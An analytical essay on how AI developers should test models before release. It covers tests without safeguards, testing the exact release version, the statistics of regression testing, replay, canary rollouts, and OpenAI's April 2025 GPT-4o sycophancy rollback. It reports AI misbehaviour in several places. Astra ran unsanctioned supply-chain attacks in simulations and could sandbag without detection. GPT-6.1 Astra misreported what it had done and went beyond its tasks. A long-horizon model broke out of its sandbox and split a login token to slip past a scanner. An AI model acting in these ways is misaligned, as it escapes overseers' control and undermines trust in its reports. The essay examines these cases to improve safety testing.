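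Bowen and colleagues also discuss the sensible objection that requiring both tests is unnecessary, because a company can show that a model is safe with one convincing argument, either that the model can't do the harm or that its safeguards prevent it. They answer that the second result helps the company prepare for future models and for the worst case. That is a good reason to report both results, but it partly concedes that the sign-off doesn't need both. If a thorough test finds no dangerous capability in the unprotected model, that result can settle the question of misuse on its own. If the test does find one, the result rules out publishing the weights and helps the company decide how well to guard them, but someone still has to test the safeguards to find out whether a restricted online service would be safe.

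The paper deals with misuse by people and says explicitly that it does not address models that act against their developers.

### Astra with its classifiers off

On September 28, 2026, AISI published a test of Astra that shows how hard it can be to interpret a result obtained without safeguards. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI gave the model difficult security challenges and watched whether it attacked software outside the challenge. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The test was a simulation in which other language models produced the responses to Astra's actions. In the scenario, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI tested Astra before its release and without the cyber classifiers, the separate filters OpenAI uses to block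 this kind of activity.

According to Help Net Security, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The 29.2% therefore mainly measures propensity, although the model also has to be capable of the attack. Astra still had some protection in these runs, because switching off an outside filter leaves the model's own training in place.

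Suppose a fraction *f* of real tasks resembles AISI's scenario and the safeguards block a fraction *b* of the attacks. The rate of completed attacks in service would then be roughly *f* × 0.292 × (1 − *b*). Taking 29.2% as the rate for the released product assumes that every task resembles the scenario (*f* = 1) and that the safeguards block nothing (*b* = 0). AISI's test measured neither *f* nor *b*, but if, for illustration, *f* were one in 10,000 and *b* were 95%, the rate would be about 1.5 attacks per million tasks. Even at that rate, a service that handles millions of tasks a day could have several attacks a day.

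The figure also depends on the scenarios and instructions. AISI's earlier count, which OpenAI published with the model, was 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 out of 500. In the later paper, Astra still took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs under stricter wording, but those runs covered only some of the scenarios. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. AISI names this as the main limitation, since the model might behave differently if it believed the targets were real.

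A test by OpenAI, also without production safeguards, ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra not to cheat on other tasks, though it says it did not train on this one. The two tests suggest that a rate of misbehaviour measured without safeguards in one setting doesn't necessarily hold in others.

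AISI's result is relevant to OpenAI's precautions. In a simulation with the classifiers off, Astra sometimes does serious damage that none of its instructions called for, and does so more often than earlier models. Classifiers, isolation and monitoring therefore have more to prevent, and a fault in any of them matters more. AISI also warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

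### Results that are too high, and results that are too low

Many people who build or sell AI systems object that tests without safeguards overstate the danger of a protected product, and they are often right about the product. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that the network had no security staff to respond and that a set-up error put the models further inside it than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a caution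 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Overstating a danger can lead to precautions against the worst users that also hinder legitimate ones. According to Axios, the guardrails of the leading US models got in Hugging Face's way when it wanted to analyse the attack on its systems, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

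But the objection applies only to harms that the missing safeguards would have prevented. The result of testing without safeguards is still the relevant one when a developer is deciding how well to guard its weights, or how to contain an internal test that has to run with the filters off.

Poor elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. On AISI's 32-step simulation, models kept making progress as the institute let them generate more text, up to the largest amount it tried. In the Zero Energy test, the median successful run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI considers even the results it got to be a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

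The first error comes from leaving out safeguards that would be present in service, and the second from giving the model too little time, text or help. A single test can contain both, and they can't be assumed to cancel out because nobody knows their sizes well enough to subtract one from the other. Only the second belongs in *e* in the buffer calculation, and each point of it lets the model get closer to the dangerous level before the alarm goes off.

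A model could also make *e* larger by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this when told to, and found that it could without its monitors noticing. This isn't evidence that Astra has ever done it unprompted. But as long as a model might underperform undetected, a developer that relies on early capability tests to set its precautions can't put a reliable upper limit on *e*.

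## The case for deciding on tests of the exact version to be released

A capability test on a helpful-only checkpoint can show a developer how much harm it has to guard against, but not how the product behaves, because customers will use a different set of weights in a particular configuration. Any change after a test can alter behaviour, and the size of the change doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect. On this view, sign-off for release should rest on tests of the release candidate itself, just as plant managers ask for an as-left test after an instrument has been adjusted.

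Further training can weaken a model's refusals, and a new configuration can change results with no training at all. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its harness used compaction, a way of keeping relevant information available during a long task. A bigger budget of generated text can also raise scores, as it did in AISI's 32-step simulation. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify the system that was tested, so OpenAI wants evaluators to report the harness, tools, safeguards and budget as well.

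Taken literally, the argument would mean discarding too much evidence. If experts spend a month attacking a checkpoint and the developer then makes a week's worth of small changes, the month's results are still somewhat useful. The practical dispute is about what a developer has to show before applying those results to the release version.

### The o1 system card

This dispute became public in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Readers of its system card, dated December 5, noticed that o1 did worse on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks than o1-preview, the version released in September. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well, and that the released model was better. He added that OpenAI now had to write system cards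 more often, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, found it unacceptable that OpenAI had tested a weaker model for the o1 system card, which was meant to establish whether o1 was dangerous. He also suspected that the tests had failed to bring out the model's full abilities. METR had estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own tests of o1 were probably spurious, with the model misusing its tools, for example. thezvi worried that the two mistakes together could one day lead a company to rate a model "Medium" when it was really "High". Under OpenAI's rules at the time, Medium was the highest rating at which it could release a model.

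In a section added to the card on December 19, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had run the refusal and jailbreak tests on the version released on December 5. It had used a "near-final" checkpoint for the external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for the dangerous-capability tests under its Preparedness Framework. The two versions shared a base model, and the training in between had improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. OpenAI called these improvements incremental and judged that the earlier results still applied. So thezvi, who wrote before OpenAI added this section, had overestimated how much of the card described another version, but he was right about the dangerous-capability tests.

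OpenAI's reasoning is plausible for some of those tests. Teaching a model to format its answers properly probably doesn't teach it virology. The reasoning is much less convincing for tests of the model as an agent, which has to call tools in the right format and follow instructions over many steps. Roon had cited weak instruction-following as a reason for the low scores. The change that OpenAI considered too small to matter could therefore have raised o1's results in cybersecurity and autonomy, the two categories that OpenAI had rated "Low".

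None of this shows that o1 deserved a higher rating. But OpenAI could have run a sample of the agent tasks on both checkpoints and published the comparison, and the card gives only OpenAI's conclusion. The card was also soon out of date, because it does not cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17, two days before explaining which versions it had tested.

### What later system cards report

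OpenAI (2025) did better with its next card, for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on January 31, 2025. It listed the checkpoints from the start and ran nearly all the tests on the one it launched. For the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, it again used a near-final checkpoint and argued that the later changes were small. This division seems sensible, because a company can rerun automated tests on a new checkpoint fairly easily, whereas the public jailbreaking contest for o3-mini had opened on January 4, almost four weeks before launch. Even so, OpenAI warned that the production model might perform differently because of its system prompt, final parameters and other factors.

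OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods, then with its newest automated attackers. It left the outside filters off for both the jailbreak tests and the main refusal tests, but tested behaviour towards users under 18 with their extra protections on. Much of the card therefore covers the trained model that customers get, but only part of the system around it.

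Even a test of the right model can give inaccurate results if it is set up incorrectly. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

xAI, the developer of Grok 4, has made the clearest claim to have tested the exact version it released. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, xAI said it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests. It did not name the outside testers, so the claim is hard to check.

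### How long outside evaluators had, and with which version

Outside evaluators usually get less time than the company's own staff, and often an earlier version of the system. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that companies and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so some figures could be wrong.

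| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time | Version received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting from first access 4 weeks before launch | An early checkpoint at first; OpenAI also gave outside testers final launch candidates |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | An early snapshot |
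| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | A pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than the 12 days between first access and launch | Two checkpoints, received two days apart |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in answers to its survey, that GPT-5's testers also received final candidates. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with Astra in September 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the evaluators named in the table, only METR had access to a model that far ahead of launch, and its first checkpoint of GPT-5 was an early one. Google and xAI reported longer periods in the survey, up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five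 for Grok 4, but neither company named its testers.

Too little time can leave an evaluator with no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. AISI had three working days with the same model.

Evaluators also have limited freedom to publish what they find before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Once a model is public, anyone can test the deployed version and publish the results without the company's permission. Independent evidence about the exact version is therefore easiest to get after the release decision has been made.

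Access itself is voluntary in Britain. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. AISI later published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has not lost all access to OpenAI's models. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

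### How many trials it takes to tell two versions apart

A developer that can't repeat every test on the release candidate can do regression testing, which means running the same tests on the old and new versions and checking whether anything has become worse. This works well for a specific known failure. For example, one successful attempt is enough to prove that a previously fixed jailbreak works again.

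Differences in rates are harder to establish. Suppose Heron's old version gives harmful help in 2 of 1,000 trials and the release candidate does so in 5 of 1,000. This result does not establish a difference, even though the observed rate more than doubled. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the seven failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split of 5 to 2 or more uneven would occur about 45% of the time (a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.45).

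The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the versions are equally safe. A 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 1 point, and a developer might well refuse to release a model whose failure rate had risen by a full point. "No significant difference" is a poor criterion for a sign-off because a developer can meet it more easily by testing less. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable rise in advance and require the interval to lie below it.

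If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change when the test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. The same formula works for success rates.

| Change between versions | Trials needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 40% to 50% | about 385 |
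| 2% to 4% | about 1,100 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | about 11,700 |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | about 118,000 |

With only 1,000 trials per version, an exact test would detect a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% about one time in 20.

Running both versions on the same prompts helps somewhat, because the developer can ignore prompts where their results match. If the old version's two failures are among the candidate's five, three prompts went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. The *p*-value is then 0.25, which is still weak evidence, but engineers can read those three transcripts and may see at once what went wrong.

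A test run with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

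The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 100 prompts give less information than 1,000 different prompts, since a model that handles a prompt safely once will probably do so again. Published error margins can also be too narrow. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI cautioned that its method of repeatedly resampling the observed attempts can understate uncertainty when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the data contain no failures, every resample will also have none, and the margin of error will be zero.

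The choice of prompts can also favour the new version. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra from attacks designed to work on earlier GPT models, and noted that those models' lower scores were therefore expected. A developer also needs attacks aimed at the new version to find other weaknesses, because replaying old attacks only shows whether old weaknesses have returned.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

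In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that it did so because of internal test results. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking.

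Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports one improvement in the new model, which was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The two changes may be connected, since a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also be more willing to get past a restriction. Jain said it was difficult to balance the two.

This is the best recent case for testing each version separately. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra stayed within its limits more often than its predecessor. If OpenAI had treated GPT-6.1 Astra as an incremental improvement and relied on the earlier Astra's results, as it had done between the two o1 checkpoints, it could have missed the regression.

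The case is limited evidence because OpenAI did not say which two evaluations the model had failed or by how much. Outsiders don't know whether the change was large, whether it would still hold after the arithmetic above, or whether OpenAI tested a finished release candidate or something earlier. The decision also concerned release to customers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that Jain described the bar as particularly high for models released to users, so employees may have been able to keep using the model. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

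### Short deadlines, a changing candidate and repeated fixes

Developers object first that there isn't time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI defended its use of automated tools and "near final" models.

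The table of trial numbers suggests that near-final testing is defensible for results that a developer can quickly recheck on the release candidate. If Heron's near-final checkpoint solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, about 385 attempts with each version would probably show whether the release candidate had risen to 50%. A developer can do that in the last days before launch if each task takes minutes, but not if each takes two days, as some of AISI's do, unless it can run hundreds of copies at once. For rare failures, a quick final check will miss even a doubling of the rate, so the developer has to run the large test on the candidate itself or admit that it doesn't know the candidate's rate.

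The candidate also keeps changing, partly because developers fix the flaws that testing finds. If evaluators find a jailbreak in the third week and the developer trains Heron to resist it, the result is a new version, and a strict rule would require testing to start again. A developer under such a rule would be tempted to leave small flaws alone. It would also have to freeze the model for the whole testing period. Twenty business days is about four weeks, whereas OpenAI updated o1 after 12 days. The developer can reduce the retesting by blocking the jailbreak with an outside filter. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the capability results for the bare model still hold and only the tests of the complete system need repeating. If the developer retrains the weights, it has much more to check.

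Repeated fixing can also make a test overstate a model's safety. Suppose Heron fails 20 of 1,000 test prompts, and engineers train it on those 20 and similar ones until it passes all 1,000. The 3/*n* rule, which would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, no longer applies because the engineers shaped the model to fit these prompts. If the training removed only half of the underlying weakness, Heron would still fail about 10 of 1,000 new prompts.

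A developer can get a misleading pass without training on the test. Suppose a candidate must complete 1,000 fresh trials with no failures, and every candidate has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the developer tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The sign-off should therefore record how many candidates took the test before one passed.

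The usual remedy is to keep some tests away from the people and programs that fix the model. For Astra, OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data. Six days after the release, it updated the card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built only after training. Held-out tests also become less reliable with use, since a developer that sees a failure on one and repairs it has begun to fit the model to that test. For the final decision, the developer needs prompts that nobody has used to choose or repair a candidate, and has to write new ones each time a candidate fails.

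## The case for deciding on evidence from operating conditions

Even if a developer writes new prompts for a final test, it can't foresee everything that users will ask, or what Heron will do in the ninth hour of a job with live tools. On the third view, sign-off for release should therefore be provisional. The developer lets a limited number of people use the system, watches what happens, and then expands, holds or withdraws the release. The Savannah River engineers similarly used results from valves that had spent years in service to decide how long other valves could stay in service.

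Laboratory prompts are often a poor sample of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared results on OpenAI's test sets of deliberately difficult prompts with what ChatGPT users encountered after each release. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, extremist content rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, although neither model gave an unsafe answer on the matching test. Content about violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, while the share of unsafe answers on the matching test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The extremism figures are based on a couple of dozen cases at most. Difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under pressure, but they predict poorly how often it will misbehave.

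Laboratory tests are also small. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). So a failure too rare to appear in the test can happen daily in deployment.

Real tools, other people and long tasks add ways for things to go wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a system introduces more sources of variation than testing a model, and testing several agents together introduces still more.

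### Replaying real work on a new version

The safest way to gather evidence from operating conditions is a shadow deployment. The old version keeps serving users while the new one receives copies of their requests, and the developer records the new version's answers without sending them to users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses such as medicine, because reviewers can check the answers without putting a patient at risk.

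Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use past conversations instead of live ones:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks through the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix a way of counting each kind, and the rate they find is their forecast for the released model.
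5. After release, they count again in the same way and compare.

The researchers tested replay on four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all categories. In the categories of disallowed content, such as extremism, which are the only ones the difficult prompts cover, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well overall. Replay beat it in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed substantially. So replay seems most useful when something has gone wrong, which is when a developer needs it. The researchers had revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before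 they looked at the outcomes.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay set-up and the real product.

Those differences matter more for agents. If the new Heron opens a file that the old one never opened, the recorded session contains no response to return. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. In a separate study of coding work by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge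 model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without those resources. This is encouraging, but the study covers one kind of work at one company, and a simulation that the judge can't tell from a real session might still differ in a way that changes the agent's behaviour.

Replay is also limited by the number and age of the conversations. A million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million, and none of them can show what people will try after the model gains a new ability.

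Statistical methods can get somewhat more out of a small sample. A prompt that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer another time. Jones and colleagues measured that chance for each prompt and extrapolated from how the highest values grew as they added prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin for a release decision, since it could separate one failure a week from more than one a day. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a newer method for the same problem.

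### A staged release of Heron

In a canary release, the developer sends a small share of real users' traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after laboratory tests, replay and shadow mode, and allows full release only once the monitoring and the means of withdrawing the new version have been tested.

Suppose Heron handles a million requests a day, and the new version has a flaw that causes a serious failure once in every 100,000 uses. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

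| Stage | Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of traffic for one day | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10% of traffic for three days | 300,000 | 3 | about 95% |
| All traffic for one day | 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A clean first day is therefore very weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because a version with the flaw would have one nine times out of ten. Developers often describe their stages in percentages and hours, which hides how much evidence they are collecting. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt and watching it for 24–48 hours. For Heron, that would mean between 50,000 and 200,000 uses and a 39% to 86% chance of at least one failure. A product with 1,000 requests a day would get at most 200 uses, which could reveal only common problems.

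The table's figures also hold only if somebody notices every failure. If monitoring and complaints together catch half of the failures, the chance of detecting at least one during 300,000 uses falls to 78%. If they catch a tenth, it falls to 26%.

The developer then needs a threshold for stopping. For a harm where one case is too many, the threshold has to be one. For a minor harm, that threshold would be too strict. If the developer could tolerate one failure in 100,000 uses, stopping at the first failure in 300,000 uses would halt a version that just meets that standard 95% of the time. A threshold of seven failures would halt that version about 3% of the time, and would halt a version that fails once in 30,000 uses about 87% of the time. The developer should choose the number before the release begins, because a team that has a launch date to meet can usually find a reason not to count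 some of the failures.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers, such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. It also warns that the logs can leak private information unless the operator removes sensitive details and restricts access.

Comparing the new version with last month's figures can mislead, because users and topics change, and so does any system that learns in use. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. It is better to compare the new version with the old one over the same days, with users assigned at random. Even then, conditions during the trial may not last. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), canary releases are standard for ordinary software,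 but researchers have done little formal work on using them for models in changing conditions.

If the count reaches the threshold, the developer rolls back to the earlier version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), which describes how companies build and release such software, explains that the rollback has to include the whole configuration. Restoring the old weights but keeping the new prompts and search index could create a combination that nobody has tested. Many companies may not be able to roll back quickly. In Monte Carlo's survey *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), 36% of 260 engineers and leaders at large organisations said they could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring such systems, so it has an interest in that finding.

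### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

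Before launch, the model did well on automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and decided to launch the model.

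The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

By then people had found some alarming answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

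Within days, wide use exposed a problem that the formal tests had missed, which supports the third view. But the A/B test was also evidence from real use, and its results favoured the release. It mostly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A trial ten times as large would probably have given the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error. The best warning came from experts before the launch. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A one-day canary release would also have missed such changes.

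OpenAI said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### The long-horizon model of 2026

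Long tasks can bring out misbehavior, as they did in a later OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to it, and it then misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026).

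In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the barrier keeping it off the internet, then got out and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions because the command contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran, so the full token never passed through the scanner.

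OpenAI paused access and reviewed the incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been bad at. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

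To check the result, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is good evidence that a short test can miss a persistent model's failures, but weaker evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gave no counts for the replay, the model didn't always try the same thing again, and tests built from past incidents cover only failures somebody has already seen. Some outsiders might also dispute "low severity", since one of the missed actions was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason.

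The contest entry also came from what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation, so the line between testing and use is less clear than the third view suggests. A long task and a route to the real internet exposed the problem, and a laboratory test can have both.

### How often tested systems fail in use

Surveys suggest that many companies have had similar surprises with products built on AI, though the figures are rough. The technology news site VentureBeat (2026) surveyed 157 companies and reported in July that half had released an agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. The site surveyed 140 people in August, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of those whose organisations test before release had seen this happen in the past year. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*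 (Kota, 2026) reports that in October, 42% of those who test said their tests had missed failures, about half of which had reached customers.

If "half" refers to respondents, October's figure for failures that reached customers is about 21%, a third of August's. Systems are unlikely to have improved that much in two months. The surveys drew on different self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the questions may have differed. Kota puts the usual range at 42% to 52%, which doesn't fit August's result. With 140 respondents, sampling error alone is about eight points either way.

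The surveys also count organisations rather than systems. A company that released 50 agents and had one fail counts the same as a company whose only agent failed. The results are decent evidence that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee a system will perform well in use, but they don't show how likely a tested system is to fail.

Some companies seem to have become less willing to rely only on automated tests. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who allow some changes to live systems on automated tests alone, or are working towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop could also partly reflect a change in who answered.

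### Who bears the harm while the evidence comes in

Critics can fairly object that this approach uses customers as test subjects. Someone has to suffer a failure before the developer can count it, and that person may not know about the trial. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Supporters reply that a developer can keep the exposure small. They are partly right, because giving the new version to fewer users reduces the number of failures between the first detection and the rollback. At full traffic, Heron's flaw causes 10 failures a day, so a four-day delay, roughly what OpenAI needed with GPT-4o, would add 40. At 1% of traffic, the same delay would add 0.4 on average. But limiting exposure doesn't reduce the number of failures up to and including the first one detected. If Heron's monitoring catches half of all failures, an average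 of two will happen by the time it catches one, whether the new version serves 1% of users or everyone, though they will take longer to happen at 1%.

Developers can also choose who takes the risk, by starting with their own staff or volunteers, and can limit what the system may do without approval. Many already set such limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of the agents it studied took at most 10 steps before a person had to step in. But a trial of 10-step tasks can't show how the agent behaves over 1,000 steps.

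The reply does not hold when a single failure would be catastrophic. If society could accept at most one such failure in a billion uses, the 3/*n* rule would require about three billion uses without one, and the first failure would already be a catastrophe. In such cases, evidence from use can help only through warning signs, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked.

It also fails when rollback can't undo the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the long-horizon model's contest entry, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The entry disclosed only a way to train a small model faster. If it had disclosed someone's medical records or a method for making a weapon, withdrawing the model would not have undone the disclosure. Rollback also can't recover weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied.

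Limiting a trial to a small group of users also doesn't protect people outside the group. Agents with network access can damage a company that never agreed to the trial, as they did at Hugging Face. A small trial provides little evidence about deliberate misuse, because a random 1% of users will include few skilled attackers, and those attackers can wait for the full release.

A two-day trial is too short to detect slow harms, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. The developer would have to follow the same people for weeks or months, keep a comparable group on the old version, and measure harm in a way that doesn't depend on whether users enjoy the conversations.

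## How changes to models differ from changes to equipment

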